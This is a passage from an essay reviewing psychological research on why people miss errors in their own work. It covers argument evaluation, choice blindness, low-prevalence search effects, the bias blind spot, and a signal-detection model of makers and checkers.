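About half the participants said they had noticed the swap. Those with the right answer noticed more often than those with a wrong one, by 64% to 41% in the first experiment and 61% to 30% in the second. People who understood a problem probably found it harder to believe that they had given a wrong answer. The participants who had not noticed therefore had the valid answer less often than the full group, and those who had it may have been less sure why it was right. This could have made them more willing to reject a sound argument, in which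 case the experiments understate how well people tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

The researchers thought the 53% was, if anything, too high. Of the people in the first experiment who said they had noticed, only 32% could identify the altered problem. To check whether participants were hiding what they knew for fear of losing their 70-cent payment, the researchers assured half of the second group that they would be paid whatever they answered. The assurance made little difference, with 48% of those who received it reporting that they had noticed, compared with 44% of the others.

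The swap comes from research on choice blindness, people's apparent failure to notice when someone swaps their recorded choice for another. In the original 2005 experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They pointed out the swap in only 13% of trials. Many psychologists concluded that people have poor access to the reasons for their own choices.

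Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested a simpler explanation, that people notice the exchange and say nothing. Of their 64 participants, 41 chose between colour photographs on a computer and 23 between black-and-white faces. In 8 of the 30 trials, the computer then displayed the picture they had not chosen and asked them to explain their choice. An eye tracker recorded their pupil size, because pupils widen when people are surprised. After the experiment, participants looked through all the pairs and marked those they thought had been exchanged.

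Participants spoke up in 56% of the exchanged trials with photographs and 60% of those with faces. They later marked many of the others correctly, and Grassi and colleagues estimated that, across both experiments, people had noticed 65.5% of the exchanges they had not mentioned at the time. Pupils were wider on unmentioned exchanges than on ordinary trials, and pupil width did not differ reliably between mentioned and unmentioned exchanges.

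Ten people in the photograph experiment never mentioned an exchange, and nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Among those who mentioned only some exchanges, the most common explanation was that they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

The estimate of 65.5% depends heavily on the photographs. Participants correctly marked 83% of the unmentioned exchanges with photographs but only 29% of those with faces, which are harder to remember. They might also have worked out afterwards which picture they must have chosen. The pupil data are less open to that objection because the eye tracker recorded them before participants explained their choice. However, only 16 usable trials involved photographs whose exchange participants neither mentioned nor later marked, which is too few to show whether they had missed those exchanges.

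These results cast more doubt on studies that rely on people speaking up spontaneously than on the syllogism experiments. Trouche and colleagues described the swap and asked everyone directly whether they had noticed it. When Grassi and colleagues asked a similar question, every participant who answered said yes. Many people who would have stayed silent during the syllogism task therefore had a good chance to say afterwards that they had noticed the swap, and about half of the participants said so.

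Someone who vaguely recognised their own wording, or who assumed they had clicked the wrong answer, could still have honestly denied noticing any alteration. If 17 of the 86 people in the second experiment recognised their argument and all returned to their real answer, the other 69 would have rejected their own argument 72% of the time, more than the reported 58%. If all 17 instead played along and kept the answer on the screen, the rate among the other 69 would be 48%.

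Unreported recognition is more of a problem for the finding that people could tell good arguments from bad. People with valid answers were more likely to report the swap, so they were probably also more likely to recognise their argument without reporting it. If they then returned to the answer they remembered giving, they would appear to have accepted a good argument on its merits. To explain the whole difference between 69% and 43%, about 14 of the 37 people with valid answers would have had to do this, and none of the 49 with invalid answers. That seems like a lot, but fewer people could explain part of the difference.

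### Authorship or disagreement

Even if the deception had fooled every participant, they would have believed both that someone else had written the argument and that they themselves had reached a different conclusion. Either belief may have made them judge the argument more critically. They may also have done so because they expected a stranger to be wrong more often than themselves, an expectation that Mata and colleagues have studied.

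Disagreeing with an argument is enough to make people scrutinize it more. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), Edwards and Smith surveyed students' opinions, then invited some of the students back four to six weeks later. In the first of their two experiments, 54 students read 14 short arguments, one for each side of seven issues, including the death penalty, and rated each argument's strength. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because executions risk killing innocent people. The students also listed the thoughts that came to mind about each conclusion.

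The researchers had written all the arguments, so no student was judging their own work. Roughly half the students were on each side of each issue, which meant that the same argument agreed with some students' beliefs and contradicted those of others. Students spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, raised more objections to them and rated them as weaker.

Edwards and Smith attribute this to how readers search their memory. An argument automatically brings the reader's existing beliefs to mind. The reader largely accepts an argument that fits those beliefs, but deliberately searches for material to undermine one that conflicts with them. This search takes time and mostly turns up objections. It will uncover real flaws that a sympathetic reader misses, but it may also lead the reader to reject a sound argument.

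The arguments in this experiment were all meant to be moderately strong, so the results don't show whether disagreement makes people better at telling good arguments from bad or only more likely to reject both. Trouche and colleagues cite earlier research on syllogisms in which, when people disagreed with the conclusion, they rejected more arguments and were also better at telling valid ones from invalid ones. If that is right, disagreement could explain everything that happened after the swap, without authorship making any difference.

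This would be consistent with selective laziness as its proponents define it. They suggest that people examine any argument superficially when they agree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it, and that authors are lenient because they nearly always agree with themselves. But it would change what the theory implies about choosing someone to check an argument. A colleague who already accepts the memo's conclusion might miss the same gap its author missed, while an author who has since changed their mind might find it.

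Some evidence suggests that ownership alone can make people favour a theory. The British Psychological Society describes three studies in which Aiden Gregg and colleagues asked people to imagine that a theory was theirs, which made them more inclined to believe it. The participants had not invented the theory or written anything in its defence, so neither effort nor memory can have caused the preference. This preference could make people slower to flag errors in their own theories, but the studies don't show that it makes them worse at telling true theories from false ones.

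On the other hand, Mercier and Sperber report an experiment in which people received equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted. In what they call preliminary results, the source did not seem to affect how people evaluated the arguments. If it matters so little whether people trust the source, it may also matter little whether they are the source themselves, although people have more at stake in their own arguments.

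To separate authorship from disagreement, researchers would have to vary them independently. Some participants would see their own argument under a stranger's name while believing that they and the stranger had given the same answer. Others would see it under their own name after being persuaded to adopt a different answer. The 2018 study describes a similar experiment on forecasts by Harvey and Harries, who varied both a forecast's actual source and the source named on its label. People gave a forecast less weight only when it both came from someone else and was labelled as someone else's. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment on arguments and measured whether people can tell good ones from bad.

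### The argumentative theory and its critics

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that people are so uncritical of their own arguments because reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments, and only incidentally for correcting one's own beliefs. Reasoning here means finding and evaluating reasons, which makes up a small part of the inferences people draw.

The theory makes different predictions for speakers and listeners. Speakers want to persuade, so it predicts that they will mostly produce arguments for their own side and put little effort into each one. In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Mercier gives the example of a couple, Sarah and Martin, choosing between two apartments. Martin prefers the one with the shorter commute for him. Sarah could object that her own commute would be longer, that it would take her through a bad part of the city, or that she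 has had the longer commute for years. Martin can offer a simple argument and see which objection she raises, which takes less work than anticipating them all.

Listeners, by contrast, lose out if a bad argument persuades them, but also if they ignore a good one. They should therefore be demanding but objective, especially when an argument challenges what they believe. On this account, a lazy first argument does little harm in a conversation, since someone else will examine it, but it does harm when people reason alone or with others who already agree with them.

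Mercier supports the theory with research on group discussion. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. People working alone usually defend their first answer, but a group member with the correct solution nearly always convinces the others. Such results show that people can recognise a good argument against their own answer. They are weaker evidence for the evolutionary part of the theory, because groups could benefit from discussion even if reasoning evolved for another purpose.

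In *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin* (2011), the philosophers Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran questioned the argumentative theory's claim that reasoning is for persuading people. If it were, they argued, discussion should make everyone quicker at defending what they already believe, yet people in groups change their minds and get closer to the truth. Drawing on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, they proposed that private reasoning is a conversation people have learned to hold with themselves, and that its purpose is to reach conclusions. They conceded that people's preference for evidence on their own side fits the argumentative theory better.

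Their first objection has a fairly good answer. The theory gives listeners a function too, and a listener who could never be persuaded would gain nothing from listening. But the theory needs evidence that listeners really are objective, and other critics have focused on this point.

In a commentary published alongside theirs, the philosopher Maralee Harrell argued that people without special training are poor at evaluating arguments. She cited studies in which people's view of who had to prove their case depended on who spoke first, and in which they mistook harmless repetition for circular reasoning. People also tended to reason worse when they took part in an argument than when they watched one. This last finding is a problem for the theory, because participants have more reason than spectators to be demanding.

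People also prefer arguments that match their beliefs, as Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) found in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*. This replicated a study by Deans-Browne and Singmann in which prior belief affected the perceived quality of everyday arguments more than their actual quality did. But people in the replication still rated good arguments above both inconsistent ones and ones that appealed to authority.

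Mercier explains such results by proposing that people evaluate an opposing argument objectively and then think of counterarguments, which go unanswered because the person who made the argument isn't there to reply. He notes that participants in other studies distinguish strong arguments from weak ones, and that discussion changes minds more effectively than a written message. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a reader who judges an argument fairly and then thinks of five objections will give it much the same rating as a reader who was biased from the start.

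Mercier and Sperber say what would count against their theory, including evidence that people are deeply biased against reasons that challenge their views. Edwards and Smith's results and the ratings of everyday arguments are some evidence of this bias. Both fit a milder version of the theory, in which people examine opposing arguments more closely than their own but not impartially.

Another dispute concerns a puzzle about a man who buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He makes $20, but some people subtract $10 because he paid more to get the horse back than he had sold it for. The psychologists Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi found that people who had made this mistake accepted the correct solution only if the explanation addressed what had misled them. Mercier and Sperber replied that the experiment involved no group discussion and that the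 participants' own reasoning already included the correct calculation, so repeating it gave them no reason to stop subtracting the $10. They may well be right, but if so, a valid argument from someone else can fail to expose an error even when the two people disagree.

### Arguing against oneself

If authors are lenient because they look only for support, one remedy is to make them look for objections. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and had them rate how likely their chosen answer was to be right. People are usually too confident in this task. When participants first wrote down reasons for and against each answer, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. In a second experiment, writing a reason against the chosen answer also improved this match, but writing a reason for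 it did not.

One would expect this if people already think of supporting reasons without being asked. It also fits the syllogism experiment, where having to justify an answer did not improve it.

However, people can become better calibrated without getting better at finding their errors. Suppose someone answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and is 85% confident in every answer. If listing contrary reasons lowers their confidence in every answer to 70%, they are perfectly calibrated but still can't tell which 30 answers are wrong. In detection terms, they are readier to suspect an error but no more sensitive to which answers are wrong. Listing objections would help an author find the faulty step in a memo only if the objections were more convincing where the argument is weak.

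Practice with real opponents may improve the objections people raise to their own arguments. Mercier cites studies in which students who had argued extensively with others later wrote more balanced essays, anticipating more counterarguments and using better evidence. Arguing had exposed them to objections they might not have thought of alone, and some of the benefit carried over to new topics.

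## Expecting errors from others but not from oneself

A reader who trusts the writer will give an odd sentence the benefit of the doubt. In the syllogism experiments, people may have rejected their own arguments when these were presented as a stranger's partly because they expected a stranger to be wrong more often than themselves. Such an expectation can change how many errors people flag without changing how well they tell errors from correct work.

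### How the expected error rate sets the threshold

Suppose the evidence x that a sentence contains an error follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for correct sentences and on d' for sentences with errors. If missing an error is as bad as flagging a correct sentence, a checker does best by flagging every sentence that is more likely wrong than right.

Which sentences those are depends on the expected error rate, p. Before the checker looks, the odds that a sentence contains an error are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, evidence x multiplies these odds by exp(d'x − d'²/2), which is the height of the error curve at x divided by the height of the other. The odds pass 1 when x reaches

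threshold = ln((1 − p)/p)/d' + d'/2

The second term is the point halfway between the two curves, where the threshold belongs if half the sentences contain errors. The first term is the criterion c, which grows as the checker expects fewer errors. For a checker with a d' of 1.5, the formula gives these results:

| Expected error rate | Threshold | Errors flagged | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
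| 50% | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| 20% | 1.67 | 43% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 2.71 | 11% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3.81 | 1% | under 0.01% |

A checker who expects errors in 20% of sentences flags 43% of the errors, while one who expects errors in 5% flags only 11%, even though both are equally able to tell good sentences from bad.

If 10 of 200 sentences contain errors, a checker who expects an error rate of 5% will miss about nine of the errors and flag perhaps one correct sentence. A checker who expects 20% will miss about six but flag nine correct sentences, making about 15 wrong decisions instead of 10. A careful writer is therefore right to expect few errors, even though this means missing most of them. But an author and a colleague who read the same draft face the same error rate, so if they expect different rates, at least one of them is mistaken.

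Misses and false alarms are rarely equally bad. Overlooking a wrong dose, for example, is much worse than checking a correct one twice. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the two checkers flag 77% and 39% of the errors. Both catch far more than before, but the difference between them remains.

### Searching for things that are rarely there

Psychologists have studied this effect mostly in visual search, where people look for a target among similar objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% of displays did.

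Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Only about 1% of the cases the 14 radiologists saw in that time had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 inserted cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. They also raised more false alarms in the laboratory (27% against 20%), although that difference was not statistically significant.

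These rates correspond to a criterion of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory. The criterion is higher in the clinic, as the formula predicts, but the difference is much smaller than predicted. With a d' of 1.5 and the consequences of each kind of error unchanged, lowering the expected rate from 50% to 1% should raise the criterion by about 3, not 0.4. Part of the reason may be that a missed cancer in the clinic harms a real patient, which should make radiologists readier to flag doubtful cases there.

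The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, so a cleaner test changes only what people expect. Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021), in *Great expectations*, had students search for a T among shapes resembling an L. Every display contained one or two targets. The researchers told 45 students this, but told another 39 to expect "0, 1, or 2 targets". When a display had a single, faint target, the students who thought there might be none found it 70.3% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the others. The, students who thought there might be none also had fewer false alarms on these displays, 3.2% compared with 5.8%. The researchers tested one group after the other instead of assigning students at random, but the one-sentence change in instructions is the most likely explanation for a gap that large.

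The students with lower expectations also gave up sooner. When they missed a faint target, they had searched for an average of 9.4 of the 15 seconds allowed, compared with 13.7 in the other group. The formula doesn't account for this difference, because it assumes that all checkers gather the same evidence and differ only in how much they require. Someone who stops looking early has less evidence to judge, so a low expectation can reduce sensitivity as well as raise the criterion.

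Cox and colleagues gave no feedback on accuracy after the practice trials, and the difference between the groups lasted through all nine blocks of the experiment. Students who overlooked targets never found out, so their experience seemed to confirm that many displays were empty. Similarly, an author who expects a clean draft can read it quickly, find no errors and take that as evidence that the draft is clean.

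But looking longer does not always help. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes two studies in which experienced radiologists examined 30 chest radiographs, half of them abnormal. Those told to expect 9 abnormal images spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal one, while those told to expect 22 spent 17 to 18 seconds. Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues note in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* that in earlier eye-tracking studies of chest radiographs, raising expectations of abnormality lengthened inspection without changing accuracy.

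The overall evidence for a shift in the criterion is strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, found that people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so some weak results may have gone unpublished. The shift was nearly one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Writers hardly ever get such feedback, so the average from these experiments probably overstates the shift that occurs when they reread a memo.

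A rival explanation is that people's attention lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed much of the difference in misses to such lapses. People rereading their own memo for the fifth time may also lose attention out of boredom. But boredom takes time to develop, whereas the difference Cox and colleagues found was there from the first block.

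### The bias blind spot

These results can explain a self-other asymmetry only if people expect fewer errors from themselves than from others. The best-known evidence that they do is the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more than in oneself. The term comes from a 2002 paper by Pronin, Lin and Ross, *The Bias Blind Spot*.

In their first survey, 24 Stanford students read descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The descriptions called each one an "effect" or a "tendency" rather than a "bias". On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and that of the average American at 6.75. Stanford students might have good grounds to think they reason better than the average American, so the researchers asked the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The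 gap shrank, with averages of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates.

The second survey also asked about procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). On these, the students rated themselves slightly but not significantly worse than their classmates. Pronin and colleagues had predicted that the gap would disappear for these failings because people eventually notice them. A missed deadline is hard to overlook, but someone who judges a friend's work too generously just thinks the work is good.

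If that explanation is right, writers should expect typos from themselves more than they expect unfair reasoning. Colleagues will have pointed out plenty of their typos, so writers know they make them. They are less likely to have discovered that they weighed the evidence unfairly. The blind spot should therefore explain why people miss flaws in their own arguments better than it explains why they miss typos such as "form" for "from".

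Asking people to rate both themselves and others might prompt them to draw a contrast. Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, avoided this by asking each of 1,014 people about only themselves or only someone else. Participants read 16 everyday scenarios and predicted how they, or a named person, would react. In one, a professor evaluates a job candidate whom the professor knows and likes but whose publication record is average. Predicting a generous evaluation counted as attributing myside bias, the tendency to process information in favour of one's existing beliefs.

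Participants rated the influence of prior beliefs on a scale from −4 to 4, where 0 meant no influence, and gave an average of 0.26 for other people and 0.02 for themselves. The standardised difference (d, not the d' of signal detection) was .43. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one judging somebody else would have attributed more bias about 62% of the time. The tendency is therefore real but moderate, and knowing that someone is judging their own behaviour is little help in predicting how much bias they will expect.

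In a later study, Wang and Jeon had people make predictions for themselves and another person side by side, and the gap disappeared. This happened because they attributed less bias to the other person, not because they attributed more to themselves. Pronin's students had also rated both and still showed a gap, perhaps because they were rating abstract tendencies, whereas these participants had to imagine two people in the same situation. The comparison looks unpromising as a remedy for missed errors, because it would make checkers trust their colleagues more without making them more suspicious of their own work.

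Elashi and Mills (2015), in *Developing the Bias Blind Spot*, found that 7- to 10-year-olds already rated themselves less likely than other children to commit various biases. Where the gap between these ratings was larger among older children, it was mainly because they were more sceptical of others. The blind spot may therefore involve too much suspicion of other people as well as too little of oneself. An overly suspicious proofreader would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

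A survey of scientists comes closer to checking one's own work than the scenarios about soccer cleats and job candidates do. In *Biases in ecological research*, Zvereva and Kozlov (2021) asked 301 ecologists how strongly biases affected their own studies and other studies in their field. The ecologists rated the effect as high almost three times less often for their own studies than for others', and as negligible seven times more often. Some of them may have been right about their own studies. Zvereva and Kozlov suspected that researchers who care about bias were more likely to complete the survey, and such researchers may well do more to prevent it.

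### When suspicion improves checking

*Reasoning about others' reasoning* (Mata, Fiedler and colleagues, 2013) used three studies to connect the belief that other people are more biased with finding more of their errors. Participants examined identical answers to reasoning problems, which the researchers either attributed to other people or did not.

Participants with a bias blind spot detected more flawed reasoning and solved the problems better when they thought the answers were other people's. Those without a blind spot tended to do worse at both in that condition. In the second study, more deliberate thinking explained the improvement, and in the third, the benefit or harm carried over to later, unrelated problems.

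A change in the criterion would not explain all of this, because a lower threshold doesn't help anyone solve a problem. People may well also put in more effort, which does help, when they expect to find something wrong. The students searching for a faint T similarly kept looking because they knew one was there.

The results also imply that the asymmetry is not universal. Suppose that attributing work to someone else raises the hit rate by 10 percentage points among people with a blind spot and lowers it by 10 points among everyone else. If three-quarters of a sample had the blind spot, the average advantage for checking others' work would be 5 points. In an evenly divided sample, the average would be zero even though attribution affected everyone, so finding no average difference does not rule out opposite effects in two groups.

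The comparison answers had no stated author, so the studies don't show how people treat answers they believe to be their own. The researchers also could not assign people to have a blind spot, so those who had one may have differed in other ways, such as how much they enjoyed catching people out.

Mata and Almeida (2014), in *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking*, offer a clue to why someone might check another person's work less well than their own. They gave 81 people questions like the bat-and-ball problem. Most of those who answered correctly had first considered the tempting wrong answer, so they knew that others might give it. Those who gave the wrong answer mostly had no other answer in mind and assumed that other people would answer as they did. They may therefore take a stranger's identical mistake as confirmation that they were right.

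This seems to depend on the problem as much as on the person. Mata and Almeida looked at the 32 participants who had solved one tricky problem and failed another. These participants were given hints about how someone else had thought, such as that the person had answered quickly. They drew the expected conclusion about that person's answer 75% of the time on the problem they had solved, but only 38% on the one they had failed. A colleague could therefore be suspicious of an author's arithmetic but too trusting of the same author's statistics.

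### Expecting to be right and wanting to be right

People may also overlook their own errors because finding one threatens their self-image. Authors who want to think of themselves as careful have a reason not to find mistakes in their own work, but that reason doesn't apply when they check a colleague's.

Counting the errors people flag cannot distinguish this motive from a low expectation of errors. Suppose two authors have the same d'. One expects errors in 5% of sentences and flags any sentence that is more likely wrong than right. The other expects errors in 20% but hates admitting them, so flags a sentence only when at least 83% sure it is wrong. Both have a threshold of 2.71, so they will flag the same sentences.

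Research on the blind spot provides some evidence for the motive. In *Motivated bias blind spot*, Cruz and Mata (2025) described the benefits of a bias to some people and the harms of the same bias to others. The blind spot was smaller among those who read about the benefits. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* reports that people readily acknowledge their own bias when they have a moral reason for it. But these results concern what people say about themselves, and someone may deny an embarrassing bias while privately expecting to make mistakes.

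Pronin and colleagues argued that motives could not be the whole explanation, since their students admitted to procrastination, which is unflattering. They also surveyed 76 travellers at an airport to try to separate how embarrassing a bias is from how easily people notice it in themselves. This was difficult because the biases that people rarely notice also tended to be more embarrassing (a correlation of .49), so either embarrassment or difficulty noticing them could explain the blind spot for those biases.

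People's motivation can affect how much they miss in visual search. Kunar and colleagues had people without medical training look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. They falsely told one group that it was missing about 40% of the cancers, when most people missed 20%. That group missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback but had more false alarms, with no significant change in sensitivity (d'). The feedback could have made participants expect more cancers or care more about missing them. In another experiment, stressing the task's medical importance also reduced misses, even though it gave participants no reason to think cancers were more common.

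A better way to separate expectation from motive would be to ask authors for the probability that each sentence contains an error, and to pay them for accuracy. An author who merely expected few errors would give low probabilities, while one reluctant to admit errors would give the same probabilities as an outsider but flag fewer of the doubtful sentences. The test would be less clear if wanting to be right had made the author sincerely believe the draft was clean, although a large enough payment might partly counteract this.

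Researchers could also tell writers and outsiders exactly how many errors a draft contains. This should shrink or remove the asymmetry if it comes from different expectations, but not if it comes from a reluctance to find fault with oneself. But people do not always adjust fully to what they are told. Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, trained people to remove explosive cylinders from a virtual burning building. Participants who had trained with many hazards kept removing too many harmless cylinders even after being correctly told that there would now be fewer hazards. Writers who have reread their drafts for years and found nothing might likewise keep expecting few errors after being told the true number.

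A third test would have people check a stranger's text, in which they have no personal stake, after being told that a meticulous professional editor wrote it. If expecting few errors is enough to make people lenient, they should miss about as many as they do in their own writing. If they catch those errors but still miss comparable ones of their own, something other than expectation must explain the difference.

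## Checking with the knowledge that produced the error

An author can expect mistakes, want to find them and look hard for them, and still miss one because it looks right. Suppose an author who believes that percentages add up like ordinary numbers writes that a budget cut by 20% and later raised by 20% is back where it started. The author checks this by subtracting 20 and adding 20, gets zero and moves on. In fact, a budget of $100 would fall to $80 and then rise to only $96.

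The check failed because the author tested the sentence against the same false belief that produced it. Repeating the check would not help, and a colleague who adds percentages in the same way would also miss the error. The author could find the error alone by working through the sum in dollars. Catching this kind of error requires knowledge or a method that the author did not use to write the sentence, and asking a second person is only one way to get that.

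### A model of a maker and a checker

A simple model can quantify how much a second person helps. A maker and a checker face the same question, which has two possible answers. Each receives a signal, a number that sums up everything they see and know about the question. A signal is positive if it favors the right answer and negative if it favors the wrong one, but neither person knows which answer is right. Each signal is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1. Each person gives the answer their signal favors, so each is wrong about 16% of the time.

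The correlation between the two signals, r, represents what the two people have in common. At r = 0, whatever misled the maker does not affect what the checker sees. At r = 1, the signals are identical and the checker repeats every error, like the author who subtracts 20 and adds 20 again. Values in between could come from shared training, a shared source, or a question that tends to mislead everybody.

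Out of 1,000 questions, the maker gets about 159 wrong. At r = 0 the checker also gets 16% of those wrong, which is 25, and disputes the other 84%. Higher correlations give these results:

| r | Maker's errors disputed | Maker's correct answers disputed | Errors both make, per 1,000 questions | Disagreements, per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 25 | 267 |
| 0.4 | 66% | 12% | 54 | 210 |
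| 0.8 | 38% | 7% | 98 | 122 |

All three checkers are equally competent and dispute an answer whenever their own signal points the other way. Yet as r goes from 0 to 0.8, d' falls from 2.0 to about 1.2 and the criterion c rises from 0 to about 0.9. Shared knowledge alone can therefore produce figures that look like leniency toward the maker. Likewise, an author who rarely flags their own sentences may be neither proud nor overconfident.

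When the maker and checker are equally good, the checker is right in exactly half of their disagreements, whatever the correlation between their errors. Each makes 159 errors, some of them shared. At r = 0, only the maker is wrong on 134 questions, and only the checker is wrong on another 134. At r = 0.8, both numbers fall to 61. A maker who always gave way to the checker would therefore make as many errors as before, though some would be on different questions.

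Someone still has to settle the disagreements. One way is to side with the person who has stronger evidence. If both people could report the strength of their evidence accurately, this would cut the error rate from 16% to 8% at r = 0, but only to 12% at r = 0.4 and 15% at r = 0.8. Another way is to find new evidence, such as the sum in dollars. Disagreements about problems like the bat and the ball are easy to settle because the person with the right answer can demonstrate it, but it is harder when two doctors disagree about a shadow on a scan.

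The result that each person is right in half of their disagreements also depends on the two being equally accurate. A checker who errs on only 5% of questions, and whose signals are unrelated to the maker's, is right in 78% of disagreements.

### Judging oneself as if judging someone else

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, used a more general version of this model to propose that people judge their own decisions with the same computation they use to judge another person's. In the model, one internal signal drives the decision and another informs the person's confidence in it. The signals can differ because more evidence arrives after the decision, or because the brain processes them partly separately. Fleming and Daw expected the correlation between the two signals to be limited when one person judges another's decision, and suggested that it may be higher when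 people judge their own.

In this framework, people detect an error when they come to think their answer is less than 50% likely to be right. This can never happen if the two signals are identical, because anyone whose evidence favoured the other answer would already have chosen it. Fleming and Daw simulated a decision-maker who was right about 84% of the time, as in the model above. The decision-maker detected the most errors when the second signal was precise, and detection disappeared as the two signals became equally noisy and almost perfectly correlated.

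Their judge also treats the answer itself as evidence. A maker who is right 84% of the time deserves some trust, so a faint sign of error should not be enough to overrule them. At r = 0, a checker who allowed for this would dispute only 57% of the errors instead of 84%, but also only 3% of the correct answers instead of 16%. About three-quarters of these disputes would be justified. The checker's d' is unchanged, but their criterion is stricter, which is sensible here given the maker's record.

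Experiments support the idea that people use their own answers as evidence. In one cited by Fleming and Daw, participants judged whether a word solved an anagram they had studied earlier. Their confidence ratings distinguished right from wrong decisions better when made after the decision than before it. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two further experiments in which people judged their accuracy better when they had information about their own response.

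None of these experiments measured how much a person's first and second thoughts have in common, the factor that matters most for an author rereading a memo. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, also noted that research on confidence and error monitoring had concentrated on simple, discrete decisions. An extra moment may help someone who misread a flickering display see it better, but it doesn't help someone who is wrong about percentages.

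### Misdiagnoses and fresh eyes

False beliefs can also change what new evidence seems to mean. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The instruments showed that the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, was full. The operators took this to mean that the reactor was full as well, and cut back the emergency cooling. As long as they believed this, a full pressuriser seemed to confirm that they were doing the right thing. The leak continued for more than two hours, until a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift had it shut off.

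In 1984, David Woods published a study of simulated nuclear emergencies, which James Reason discusses in *Human Error*. The operators easily detected their own errors of execution, but it took an outsider, a "new mind", to identify errors of diagnosis, according to the summary in *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005). Blavier and colleagues attribute such failures to fixation, meaning that operators hold on to their first picture of the situation and cannot revise it.

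Someone who arrives in a nuclear control room during an emergency has much the same training as the crew, and so shares most of their general knowledge, including any false beliefs they learned on the same course. But the newcomer doesn't yet have the crew's picture of this emergency. If that is why newcomers notice mistakes the crew has missed, a crew that begins by explaining its diagnosis may lose some of the benefit. It would be better to let the newcomer look at the instruments first.

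The newcomer may also do better because they have no earlier decision to defend, have not spent an hour under stress, and may see clearer symptoms by arriving later. Woods's finding is good evidence that people get stuck on their own misdiagnoses, but it does not show how much of this comes from knowledge and how much from pride or fatigue.

A simulator study of 36 marine engineers suggests that the problem can begin with how people gather evidence. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, describes how the engineers dealt with faults in a simulated supertanker control room. Of their 86 errors, 26% were misidentifications of the fault and another 13% were theories formed before they had looked at enough of the system. Engineers sometimes missed an error because what they saw partly matched what they expected, and they did not look for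 anything that might contradict that expectation.

People do catch some of their own mistakes. In research by Carl Martin Allwood, which Alexander reviews, 16 people solved two statistics problems while thinking aloud. They caught 87% of their errors in execution, such as slips in arithmetic, and 52% of their errors in choosing a method. They usually spotted execution errors directly. With method errors, they were about as likely to start by suspecting that something about the result or procedure was odd as to spot them directly. A student who calculated an average height of nine metres, for example, would know that something had gone wrong but not what.

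The difference between slips and mistakes was less consistent in a second study that Alexander reviews, in which people searched a database. They made 1,277 errors and detected 1,097 of them. In one version of the task, they missed 16% of their slips and memory lapses and 18% of the mistakes they made when working out something unfamiliar. In the other version, they missed 5% and 32%.

Someone with a wrong idea of how a database works will eventually get the wrong record, or none at all, and can start to wonder why. A false sentence in a memo gives the writer no such signal until somebody acts on it. The rates from these tasks may therefore be too optimistic for writing.

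### Slips that only the maker can notice

People have an advantage over onlookers in catching their own slips, because they know what they meant to do. Blavier and colleagues give the example of someone who wants coffee but absent-mindedly makes tea. An onlooker sees a person competently making tea, so usually only the person who wanted coffee can tell that anything is wrong.

People can also feel some of their own slips as they happen. Typists often know they have hit the wrong key without looking at the screen. Scalp recordings show a characteristic electrical signal, the error-related negativity, around the time people make a wrong response in simple laboratory tasks. The signal appears early enough to suggest that the brain evaluates a response almost as soon as the person makes it.

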